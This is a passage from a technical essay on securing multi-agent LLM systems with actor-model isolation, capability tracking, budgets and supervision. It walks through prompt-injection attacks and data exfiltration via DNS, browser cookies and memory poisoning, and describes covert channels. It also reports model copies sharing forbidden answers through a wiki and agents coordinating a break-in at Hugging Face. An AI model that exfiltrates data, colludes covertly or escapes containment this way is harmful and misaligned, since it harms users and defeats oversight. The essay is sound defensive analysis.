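2. The orchestrator's program had its quarantined model summarise the records. The orchestrator's privileged model didn't see them either.
3. The program pasted the summary, planted instruction included, into a request to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider.

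Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The text was untrusted data inside the first two agents and became a trusted instruction when it reached the third. They also prove that if a group arranged as a tree has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change what an agent plans to do. The proof assumes only that agents can pass the result of one tool or agent to another.

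The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into instructions and stored values, which the recipient's privileged model can't read. The software blocks any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output. In the example, the orchestrator could tell the notification agent to send "the provided content" to Julie, but the summary would have to travel as a stored value.

On MultiAgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, all of which used boundary laundering. So the benchmark gives only slight evidence that multi-CaMeL improves on separate CaMeLs. The worked attack and the proof are stronger support. Separate CaMeLs can be enough for some attacks. They blocked a known attack in which public data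 leads a database agent to open private records, although Peters-Gill and colleagues ran only five trials of it.

Most of the loss in usefulness comes from CaMeL itself. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one for the strongest models. Most failures happened because the agent had to write its whole program before seeing any data. In some cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, which the orchestrator's program used without detecting the mismatch.

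Multi-CaMeL still lets untrusted data determine which of a program's existing steps run. If the planner's program says to email the manager when a delivery is late, a supplier's page can trigger or prevent that email. The tracking software can also miss indirect influence, and may then label a value as trusted when it isn't.

The guarantee covers only groups in which each agent has one parent and messages travel as requests and replies. Actors are usually less restricted. For example, when the web reader sends a contract straight to the file store, the exchange falls outside the tree of parents and children. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave direct exchanges between agents, message queues and loops to future work. An actor runtime could attach the labels to every message it delivers, but someone would still have to prove that this gives the same protection.

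### Agents that never message one another

If two agents have no channel between them, data from one can't become instructions to the other. In one design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a separate language model reads each document. To find this month's invoices, the system has each model read one file and answer only whether it is an invoice. The models can't contact one another, so a malicious file can't affect how another file is read. At worst, the malicious file is wrongly listed as an invoice, which a forger could also achieve with a fake invoice.

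A list of files can still cause harm if a second language model then opens those files to write an email about them. Text planted in the files would reach the second model without passing through a message from the first. The design protects that step only if the second model works from safe values, such as file numbers, or if ordinary code writes the email.

For agents that do need to coordinate, Sterling (2026) proposes in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* that each should see only its own part of the system's data. To change anything, an agent must send a proposal to a central "meta-agent", which is ordinary code despite its name. The meta-agent checks the proposal against a list of rules that must always hold and records its decision in a permanent log. In actor terms, it is a guardian in front of the shared data, and its address is the only one the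 agents need.

In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either amount, but not the total of $105,000. Agents acting separately could overspend, whereas the meta-agent would accept one proposal and reject the other. Sterling proves that the rules hold even if prompt injection causes an agent to make arbitrary proposals. This kind of proof doesn't show how much useful work the agents can still do. Sterling also provides working code for healthcare billing and the disclosure of security flaws.

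The agents may also influence each other without exchanging messages. If the meta-agent accepts a change to the shared data that contains free text, the text reaches the language model of any other agent that can see that part of the data. Restricting the shared data to numbers and fixed choices would prevent this, but it would reduce usefulness as much as typed messages do.

Any proposal that satisfies the rules goes through, whatever the reason behind it. Sterling explicitly excludes badly written rules from the guarantee. If the accounts agent's only rule were a limit of €5,000 a day, the agent could pay the same €2,000 invoice twice.

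## What can agents affect without sending a message?

The runtime can enforce the locality rule only on the messages it delivers. In the office, no chain of messages can run from the planner's group to the accounts agent's group. But suppose both agents can open the same supplier spreadsheet on a company drive. If the planner enters a false bank account number there and the accounts agent pays it, the planner has redirected a payment without sending a message. This doesn't contradict the connectivity proof, which assumes that actors share no state.

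### Files, memories and browser sessions

Agents often share state because it is the easiest way to work together. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on keeping the parts of agent systems apart. It describes shared memory as a way for attackers to plant text that later lets them steal data or take control, and warns that the damage is much harder to undo than in a system with one agent.

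Stored text can also let one of an agent's sessions affect later ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for Mac that let a malicious document or website put an instruction into the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by displaying an invisible image whose web address contained their text.

Browser sessions can give an agent much more authority than its list of addresses suggests. In Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security company describes attacks on several browsers with built-in AI agents. One attack worked like this:

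1. The user asked the agent to summarise a page that contained planted instructions.
2. The instructions told the agent to open another site, where the user was logged in, and find the user's name.
3. The browser automatically sent that site the user's cookies, the stored data that keeps someone logged in, so the site returned the user's private page.
4. The agent put the name into a web address and opened it, which leaked the name.

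An auditor would see only that the agent could contact a browser, but the agent could act as the user on every site where the user was logged in. This is a form of ambient authority. In another attack, a page got the agent to open a link that silently logged the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then have typed private information.

Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent a separate browser with no access to the user's cookies, history or stored data. The agent then can't use the user's accounts unless the user logs in again.

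The company also proposes a more flexible rule based on what the agent has read. An agent that has read no outside pages or files may contact any site. After reading a page from one site, it may contact only that site, and after reading material from two or more, it may contact none. This rule would stop the attack at the second step, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two online shops.

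### When fetching a page sends data out

The web reader can leak private data even though it only fetches pages. To fetch a page, it has to send out the page's address, which can contain that data.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a security flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted `ping`, which checks whether a machine responds. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping a made-up machine name containing them. The computer would look up the name in DNS, the internet's directory of names, and the lookup would carry the keys to the attacker's server.

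An agent can leak data even when a list limits it to approved sites. Trail of Bits got data out by looking up nonexistent addresses that contained it under wikipedia.org, which the browser's list allowed. Anyone watching unencrypted DNS traffic could read those addresses. The researchers also had an agent search Google for private data combined with rare words, then saw the searches in a tool that Google provides for website owners.

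Tools can also have side effects on the user's records. Some browsers add every page the agent visits to the user's history, so an attacker could fill the history with illegal sites.

In each case, the agent sends a permitted message to a permitted tool, and the harm happens beyond the tool. An auditor therefore has to count everything the tool contacts, including services it contacts automatically, such as DNS.

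### Lampson's confinement problem

Web pages and files are at least meant to carry information. Keeping a stranger's program from leaking a customer's data to its owner also means blocking less obvious routes, which Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, sorted into three categories:

- Storage channels use anything the operating system stores that one program can change and another can read.
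- Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill, which could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
- Covert channels use something not meant for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine.

One of his examples uses files without writing anything in them. Some operating systems refuse to open a file for one program while another is using it. Suppose the office's contract reader shares a machine with another program from the same supplier, and both can open three files called "data", "ready" and "received". The contract reader can send a bit like this:

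1. It opens "data" to send a 1, or leaves it closed to send a 0.
2. It opens "ready" to show that the bit is in place.
3. The other program keeps trying to open "ready". When the system refuses, it tries "data". A refusal means 1 and success means 0.
4. The other program opens "received" to confirm. Both programs then close their files and start on the next bit.

Lampson counted this as a storage channel, because the operating system stores which files are open. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 security criteria, instead uses "covert" for both storage and timing channels that break a system's security policy. In another example, from *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, about an early operating system, one program either fills a disk or leaves some space, and a second program gets one bit from whether its request for space succeeds.

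Timing channels are harder to block. One program can alternate between heavy computing and reading from the disk while another measures how fast the machine runs. Other programs add noise, but Lampson points out that a suitable code can get the information through as long as the effect isn't zero. Two actors that share a processor could communicate this way even if neither has an address for the other.

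Lampson considered forbidding the confined program to call any other program, but found this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He then proposed letting it call programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined. He suggested that the customer should determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from published prices. The operating system would slow the program down or add pointless disk reads to make its use of the machine match a pattern set by the customer. Because this could take a lot of computing resources, he suggested limiting how fast information could leak as a less demanding alternative.

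### How much a slow channel leaks

The Defense Department's guideline takes the easier approach of judging channels by their speed. It calls a channel of more than 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It treats channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, but recommends being able to audit channels faster than one bit in ten seconds.

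A channel of one bit per second can leak 86,400 bits, or 10,800 bytes, in a day. That is about 1,800 English words, at six characters per word including the space. The next table compares three speeds, assuming no noise and an encryption key of a common size.

| Bits per second | Leaked in a day | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,080 bytes | 43 minutes | About 2,500 years |
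| 1 | 10,800 bytes | 4 minutes 16 seconds | About 250 years |
| 100 | 1.08 million bytes | 2.6 seconds | About 2.5 years |

A limit of one bit per second would protect a large customer database, but not a password or an encryption key. Two agents that had already agreed on a plan might need only one bit to signal when to start.

However, a covert channel needs a receiver that is looking for the signal. The planner couldn't tell the accounts agent to pay someone by filling the disk, because the accounts agent has no reason to treat a full disk as an instruction. The danger is greatest when an attacker controls both the sender and the receiver, or when two agents are already cooperating.

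To close a channel completely, developers would need a property called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains the definition. Let X and Y be two programs, and let w be any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with one from Y. Let Y(w) be the output Y then receives, and let w/X be the same sequence with all of X's inputs removed. X does not interfere with Y if, for every w:

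Y(w) = Y(w/X)

A shared disk fails this test. If the planner has filled the disk, the accounts agent's request for space gets an error. If we remove the planner's inputs, the same request succeeds.

Finding every such channel in a real system takes a lot of work. The guide reports that applying one method to Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix operating system, took two programmer-years. Automated tools can raise many false alarms. One tool flagged 117 illegal flows of information in a twenty-line program, and only one was real.

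Closing covert channels can also make the system much slower. Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 paper, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, that the performance penalty seemed unreasonable. To block timing channels, the system would have to give each program a clock that depended only on that program's activity. Lipner was unsure this was possible, because users can tell the time from outside the system. Correcting bugs doesn't solve the problem either, because, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

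### Agents that run the same model

Two agents can behave alike even if neither can interfere with the other. If the planner and the accounts agent run copies of the same model, the same training has shaped both. The locality rule limits what one agent can cause another to do, but it doesn't make their choices independent.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of models and pairs of people gave the same answer to an open question, such as "Name a city", when they could not communicate. When matching answers were rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for people. When different answers were rewarded, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairing different models reduced agreement in both cases.

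*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well more than 20 models coordinate without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, but they did badly when the obvious choice depended on culture or on common sense about numbers.

This kind of agreement can help agents break rules. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model a quiz and gave each one only half of the answers. The copies could all edit a shared wiki, but could open a page only by typing its exact title. The instructions forbade sharing answers and didn't mention that copies of the same model were taking part.

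Across five models, copies found and used another copy's answer in 17% of opportunities with two copies, and in 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% depending on the model. Groups that mixed two models did this less often than the average of the two models' separate groups, because each model favoured different page titles.

The wiki connected the copies, so an auditor who drew the wiki as an actor would have found the route between them. But nobody had told any copy which titles to use. The titles worked as addresses that the copies could guess, because they tended to make up the same ones. If an agent's language model invents a "secret" name for a document, another copy of the model may guess it. A Swiss number would not have this weakness, because it is randomly generated.

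The experiment used one kind of quiz, and the large groups contained only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. More capable models didn't necessarily share more. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never used one another's answers when the instructions forbade it, but used them in 55% of opportunities when Tan and colleagues removed the rule.

Shared mistakes are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a second agent checks the accounts agent's payments, and each agent misses 10% of fake invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of fake invoices get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% get through and the second agent adds no protection.

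*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, rather than the one third expected if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance. But the paper also found more agreement between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

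*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had two models judge the same claims, and both accepted 13.3% of the false ones. Agreement alone doesn't show whether two models are both right or have made the same mistake.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, without trusting it to behave well. A reference monitor, part of the trusted computing base, checks each action the model requests against a policy. The monitor needs complete mediation, meaning that the model cannot act except through it. The trusted computing base should also be small, because the model might attack any part it can reach.

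A runtime that enforces the locality rule is a reference monitor for messages. Agents can get around it through shared spreadsheets, logged-in browsers and full disks, or through flaws in the software meant to enforce the rule. Trail of Bits notes that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the software underneath Google's Chrome, that lack weeks or months of security fixes. A planted instruction could send an agent to a page that exploits a known flaw and takes over the browser.

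The paper analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents, including those on ChatGPT's memory and Claude Code, and identifies which security principles each one violated. Some violated several.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Private data doesn't reach places it shouldn't | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
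| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | People's mistakes don't defeat the other protections | 2 |

The actor model can help most with least privilege, and with mediation if every resource is an actor. Secure information flow also needs the kind of tracking CaMeL uses.

The counts are only a rough guide. The researchers chose the attacks as representative examples and classified them afterwards, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. They also didn't test whether enforcing a principle would have stopped an attack. The paper's descriptions of some attacks list violations that its table leaves out.

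One objection is that capable agents will eventually find a way out of any container. In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another used shared infrastructure to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures show that mediation must also cover shared services and indirect routes. It accepts that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

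It also points to an advantage of explicit rules over retraining. If developers shorten the list of permitted actions and the monitor works correctly, everything already forbidden stays forbidden, whereas retraining a model to fix one behaviour can bring back another.

### Turning shared resources into actors

Developers could try to restore complete mediation by turning every shared resource into an actor. This works well for the suppliers' spreadsheet, where a guardian could let the planner change delivery dates but accept new bank account numbers only from a person.

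Treating the spreadsheet as an eighth actor that joins the two groups would raise the bound based on the arrows alone from 22 links to 8 × 7 = 56. Drawing this connection doesn't make the office less safe, because it already existed, but a tighter bound now depends on the spreadsheet actor's code.

A disk is harder to make safe. The planner can send the accounts agent a bit by filling the disk, because the disk actor will then correctly reply to the accounts agent that no space is left. The actor could prevent this by reserving a fixed amount of space for each agent, so that what the planner stores doesn't affect the replies the accounts agent gets. But then the planner couldn't use the accounts agent's spare space.

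Turning a resource into an actor can create a timing channel. If both agents used the same calendar actor, a slow request from the planner would delay the reply to the accounts agent, which could measure the delay. Answering each agent only at fixed times could hide the delay, but would make the calendar slower for everyone.

The processor is a more basic problem, because actors use it just by running. The runtime can't make them ask permission for each use, since it needs the same processor to check the request. Putting the two groups on separate machines removes this channel, though the groups may still share a network. Outside services are also a problem, since a gateway can't control where data goes after it reaches them.

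When two agents run the same model, there may be no shared resource to turn into an actor. Even if the office gave each group its own copy on its own machine, the copies might still make the same mistake. Using different models would probably help, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the models would still make some of the same mistakes.

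## Can an actor system limit, stop and restart an agent?

An actor can also use up the processor time it shares with other actors. The locality rule limits which actors the planner can contact, but not how many messages it sends, how many actors it creates or how much it spends.

Suppose the planner gets stuck in a loop and sends the web reader 1,000 requests a second, while the web reader can handle ten. Every second, another 990 requests pile up in the web reader's mailbox, the queue for its incoming messages. At one kilobyte each, the waiting requests take up about 3.6 gigabytes after an hour, and when the memory runs out, every actor on the machine may stop. Creating actors can exhaust the memory faster. If the planner creates two sub-agents and every sub-agent creates two more, the twentieth generation alone has over a million members. None of this breaks the connectivity bound, since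 all the new actors belong to the planner's group.

Runaway agents also cost money. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a system of four research agents in which two kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and it cost $47,000. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overspending from 21 agent frameworks. Khan searched specifically for such reports, so the number doesn't show how common the problem is.

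### Limits outside the agent

A bounded mailbox holds only a fixed number of messages. When it is full, the runtime has to drop new messages, refuse them or make the sender wait. If the planner and the web reader each wait for space in the other's mailbox, they can deadlock. Dropping messages can lose important ones. *Supervision Without Blocking* (2026) describes a framework in which full queues could lose or delay notices about crashes and restarts, so these notices need their own space.

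A bounded mailbox limits how many messages can wait, but not how many get through in total. A planner that sends one email a second may never fill the mail sender's mailbox, but it will send 86,400 emails a day. A guardian for the mail sender can limit the total by enforcing a daily quota. Limits can cover more than messages and money. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also proposes a ceiling on irreversible effects. In that design, the surrounding infrastructure keeps the counts, and the agent can't change the limits.

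Model calls are harder to limit, because the software learns what a call cost only after it finishes. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Khan's software avoids such overruns by reserving the most a call could cost before making it. The reservation has to be generous, and his default method set aside four to six times the actual cost. The software also can't guarantee that reasoning models stay within budget, because their providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

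### Dividing a dollar

Separate quotas for each agent don't limit the group's total use, because the planner could create more sub-agents to send more emails or make more model calls. Each sub-agent's quota therefore has to be deducted from the planner's own.

Suppose the planner has one dollar and a delegation depth of two, and hires a helper with 20 cents. A ledger, an actor made of ordinary code, keeps everyone's balance:

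1. The ledger checks that the planner has at least 20 cents and a depth above zero.
2. It moves 20 cents from the planner's balance to a new balance for the helper, and gives the helper a depth of one.
3. Before either agent makes a paid call, the ledger deducts the most the call could cost. If the balance is too small, the ledger refuses the call. Afterwards it returns whatever the call didn't use.

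The helper then spends six cents and hires a second helper with five.

| Step | Planner | Helper | Second helper | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | – | – | $0.00 |
| The planner hires the helper | $0.80 | $0.20 | – | $0.00 |
| The helper spends six cents | $0.80 | $0.14 | – | $0.06 |
| The helper hires a second helper | $0.80 | $0.09 | $0.05 | $0.06 |
| All three spend everything they have | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |

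Every row adds up to one dollar. Hiring moves money from one balance to another, and spending moves it from a balance to the last column, so neither changes the total. Since no balance can fall below zero, the agents can't spend more than one dollar in total, however many helpers they hire. For the same reason, the helper and everyone it hires can't spend more than 20 cents between them.

This proof doesn't need the depth limit, which restricts how long a chain of helpers can get. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), for example, the remaining depth must fall with every delegation. Here the second helper has a depth of zero, so it can't hire anyone. The planner could still hire 80 more helpers itself, giving each a cent. If the ledger also charged one cent for every new actor, the dollar would pay for at most 100 of them, so the number of actors created would be bounded too.

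Small mistakes in the ledger can undo the guarantee. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, accepted negative amounts, so a planner with $1 could have hired a helper with a budget of minus 20 cents and been left with $1.20. Requiring only that no helper has a larger budget than the planner is also insufficient, because a planner with $1 could then hire five helpers with $1 each.

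The ledger must also check the balance and deduct from it in response to a single message. If agents ask for the balance in one message and spend in another, two agents can see the same 20 cents and both spend it. Khan tested this kind of race with sub-agents that shared a budget. All 30 runs overspent when the program didn't coordinate access to the balance, and none of the 30 runs with a properly locked counter did.

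Now suppose there is no ledger, and the budgets exist only in the prompts. The planner's prompt sets its budget at a dollar, and the planner tells the helper that it has 20 cents. Even if both stay within their budgets, they can spend $1.20 in total, because nothing deducted the 20 cents from the planner's dollar. With five such helpers, the total could reach $2. They may also overspend, since a model can lose count or read a web page that says its budget has gone up. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their prompts. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five frontier agents tended to keep spending on tasks they were unlikely to complete.

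Telling an agent its budget may still help it plan, though the benefit is hard to measure. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) found that adding any sentence to a coding agent's prompt, even a neutral one as long as the budget message, changed its results. Ye and Tan combined budget prompts with external limits and cut average token use on coding problems from 34,606 to 3,461. But the limited agents also got at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the experiment doesn't show how much the prompts contributed. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

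### Supervision trees

The actor model has no operation for stopping or restarting another actor, so runtimes add one. In Erlang, a supervisor is an actor that starts other actors and watches them. Supervisors can watch other supervisors, which makes a tree. If the web reader crashes on a badly formed page, this happens:

1. **Failure signal.** The runtime sends the supervisor a message that the web reader has ended. As *Chorex* (2025) explains, the message also describes how it ended, such as by finishing normally or by crashing.
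2. **Restart.** The supervisor starts a new web reader. Erlang/OTP's *OTP Design Principles* describes strategies for choosing what else to restart. "One for one" restarts only the actor that crashed, "one for all" restarts every actor under the supervisor, and "rest for one" restarts the crashed actor and those that started after it.
3. **Limit.** The supervisor counts recent restarts. An example in Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* allows one restart in five seconds. If the new web reader crashes within that time, the supervisor stops all its actors and then itself.
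4. **Escalation.** The next supervisor up receives a failure signal and applies its own strategy. If restarts keep failing, the problem can reach the top of the tree. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) proposes putting a person there when the actors are AI agents.

The right strategy depends on what state the actors hold about one another. A new web reader has no record of the fetch requests the planner sent to the old one, so either the planner has to resend them or both actors have to restart.

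Supervision has worked well against ordinary faults. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports on a group of AI agents that ran on Erlang's virtual machine for 23 days. Supervisors handled 714 language-model timeouts and several sub-agent crashes without anyone stepping in, though this was one system with one operator.

A supervisor can also stop an agent on purpose, but the agent's helpers may carry on. *L3M* (2026) therefore retires all of an agent's descendants along with it. In the framework that *Supervision Without Blocking* examined, a person could also order an actor to stop while the notice of its latest crash was still waiting in a queue. The framework then recorded the crash as a deliberate stop, so an actor that kept crashing could get around the restart limit.

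### Why a restart doesn't fix a misled agent

If a planted sentence gets the planner to email the calendar to a stranger, the mail sender reports success and the supervisor receives no failure signal. Developers can turn some misconduct into a failure, for example by having a guardian stop the planner when it tries to email an outsider, but only if someone thought to forbid the action. Otherwise a person has to find out what happened and stop the planner or revoke its access.

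Restarting the planner helps if the planted sentence was only in its context, because the new planner starts with a clean context. But many agents save their memories to continue after a restart. Brady's system reloads up to 30 days of stored records when it starts. If the planner had saved a note to send the calendar to the stranger every Friday, a restart would reload it. Developers could restore an older copy of the memory, but they would need to know when the planner saved the note, and they would lose everything useful the planner had learned since. The web page would also still be there for the new planner to read.

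Automatic repair has a similar weakness. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes actors and rewrites their code when it fails. In a demonstration, a user asked for a counter that would divide by zero on reaching ten. After three errors, the model removed the division, so the counter carried on to 11 and 12 but no longer did what the user had asked. Such a repair might also remove a safety check that was stopping an agent for good reason.

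Restarting an agent cannot undo actions such as sending an email, and it may cause the agent to repeat them. Suppose the accounts agent pays an invoice and crashes before recording the payment. After restarting, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. To prevent this, the agent can give each payment a unique number and store the number before sending the request. If it retries the payment after a restart, it sends the same number, and the payment service refuses the duplicate.

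Lost replies can also break a correctly divided budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give this example, in which a coordinator may make two payments and gives one each to workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A requests its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The software controlling A waits for a while, decides that A is dead and returns A's payment to the coordinator.
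4. B spends the returned payment. Then A's original request goes through, which makes three payments.

Zhu and Wang propose reserving the money for A's payment until the payment service confirms whether the payment went through. If nobody can find out, the system writes the money off. In the earlier example, the helper's silence alone wouldn't be enough for the planner to get its 20 cents back, so some of the budget may stay reserved for a long time.

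### Tasks that take several messages

An actor handles one message at a time, so two withdrawals can't overwrite each other's balance. But most of an agent's tasks take several messages, and other actors can change the data between those messages. Suppose the planner asks the file store for a delivery date and gets 14 June. While its language model writes an email to the warehouse, someone changes the date to 21 June. The planner then sends the old date, even though every actor has handled its messages correctly.

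Khan's other 2026 paper, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls this a stale generation. It also defines three other errors:

- **Phantom tool:** an agent decides to use a tool that disappears before the agent calls it.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent builds on another agent's result, which the system later withdraws.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

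Khan used a program that searches a formal model's possible states to show that each error could occur, and proved that his detectors matched the definitions. He then ran 100 sessions of each of three tasks using GPT-4o in AutoGen, with agents that used shared records as well as messages. Stale generations occurred in 1% of sessions when two agents worked strictly in turn, 35% when three worked in a pipeline, and 100% when two agents both had to read a document before either changed it.

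Khan designed the tasks to produce different rates, so these figures don't show how often the error happens in practice. He also looked for the error in a public collection of 1,242 records from other agent systems. His software could analyse 600 of them and found no cases, mostly because the agents rarely read and changed shared data in the way the error requires.

A stale value doesn't always matter. When Khan reran the affected steps with the current value, agents reviewing a document changed their conclusion in all 43 cases. Agents writing a definition, a task that depended little on what they had read, changed theirs in none of 100.

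Keeping state private prevents some errors. Each AutoGen agent owns its state, so the agents have no built-in shared memory to overwrite. Letta, another agent system, lets several agents edit one block of memory. When Khan repeatedly asked four agents to add steps to a shared plan at the same time, 18 of 24 additions disappeared. An actor that held the plan could prevent this by accepting only requests to add a step. If it accepted a whole new plan from each agent, the last plan would still erase the others.

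Two standard methods prevent most stale generations. One locks the data while an agent works. The other lets the agent work without a lock, then checks whether the data it read has changed and rejects its change if so. In Khan's three tasks, locking eliminated stale generations, while checking left them in 3% of pipeline sessions because the software didn't check agents that read data without writing any. Locking increased the cost of a session by up to 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking added little to the cost when conflicts were rare, but each rejected change required about one extra round of text generation.

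The file store could do the checking by giving each record a version number and rejecting changes based on an old version. This wouldn't stop the planner's email, because the mail sender has no information about the date change.

Withdrawn results raise the same difficulty. Khan ran 600 sessions in which one agent made a plan, another acted on it and a third could withdraw it. The third agent withdrew the plan in 120 sessions. Without extra protection, work based on the withdrawn plan remained in all 120. Software that tracked which results depended on the plan cancelled that work every time, but it can't cancel an email that has already been sent.

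### What a message log can miss

Khan's test of tool-effect reordering shows how a record can look correct even when the actions went wrong. LangGraph, an agent framework, has a standard component that starts all of a model's requested tool calls at once. Khan gave GPT-4o-mini five database setup steps that had to happen in order. The steps took effect in the wrong order in 22 of 30 trials, and in some of those trials the system sent users to a database it hadn't yet created. The tools were simulated, but the component and the model's requests were real. Running the calls one at a time fixed the problem.

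The transcript had listed the results in the intended order every time, so a reader would have found nothing wrong. An actor system can have the same problem if its log records when the planner sent each request but not when the recipient acted on it.

A good log shows how one event led to another. Brady's system records every model call, tool use, safety decision and delegation, and links each to the step that caused it. These links are much like those between events and their activators in Hewitt and Baker's theory. An auditor could use them to trace an email back through the planner's decision to the web page that prompted it. This would be much harder with a separate list of messages for each actor, because the actors share no clock.

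If the reply to a payment request gets lost, the planner's side of the log can't show whether the payment went through, so the auditor needs the payment service's records. A message log also leaves out anything agents do through a shared spreadsheet or a covert channel. The agents mustn't be able to edit the log, and few people should be able to read it, since its messages may contain private data and secret addresses that still work.

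## Who decides which agents may reach which resources?

The actor model has no rule for choosing which addresses the launcher gives the planner, and a runtime enforces the locality rule equally well whether those addresses are right or wrong. For an ordinary program, a developer can mostly work out from the code which addresses it needs. Solitaire, for example, will need the same window and save file next year.

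An AI agent gets its task as a sentence, often long after its developers have finished building it. If a user asks it to "pay the invoice in my inbox", the agent has to read at least one email. The invoice may be attached, or the email may only link to a supplier's website. The agent may use the supplier's record to check the bank account, and then it needs a way to pay. It can't know the payee or the amount until it has read the invoice, which a fraudster may have written.

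*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the smallest set of actions that the user's request requires. The definition assumes a hypothetical oracle that supplies this set, but the paper acknowledges that real systems often can't determine it in advance.

Many companies avoid the problem by giving an agent every permission its role might ever need and relying on it not to misuse them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested how well four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, avoid such misuse with real tools. Carefully crafted attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average, or 79.05% when the agent planned its actions first. Newer models would probably do better, but these results are a poor basis for giving agents payment tools.

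Someone or something therefore has to choose a smaller set. There are four main candidates:

| Who decides | What the agent gets for "pay the invoice in my inbox" |
|---|---|
| A developer, in advance | The whole inbox, and a payment tool that accepts only known suppliers |
| The user, by selecting things | The one email the user clicked on, and one payment to a supplier the user picked |
| A parent agent | Whatever part of its own access the parent passes on |
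| A model that reads the request | The tools the model predicts, such as "read email" and "make payment" |

### A developer fixes the graph

Paying invoices is routine, so a developer can decide once what access the job needs. Silverlock calls the result a task template in *The Agent Access Model*. When a task starts, software compares the template with the authority of the person who started it. The agent gets only the access that both allow, and it can lose access during the task but never gain any.

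Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a payment processor's report against two ledgers every night. It starts with access to the report, the ledgers, the processor's support desk and a finance channel. When the agent fetches the report, the software cuts off its access to the processor and the support desk before passing the contents to the model. A note planted in a ledger contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, but the agent can no longer open one. It can still post to the finance channel, but only a status and some totals.

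This suits a job that is the same every night, but the invoice job varies more. If the email contains only a link and the template doesn't include web access, the agent gets stuck. If the developer adds web access for such cases, every run of the agent has a way to leak the inbox.

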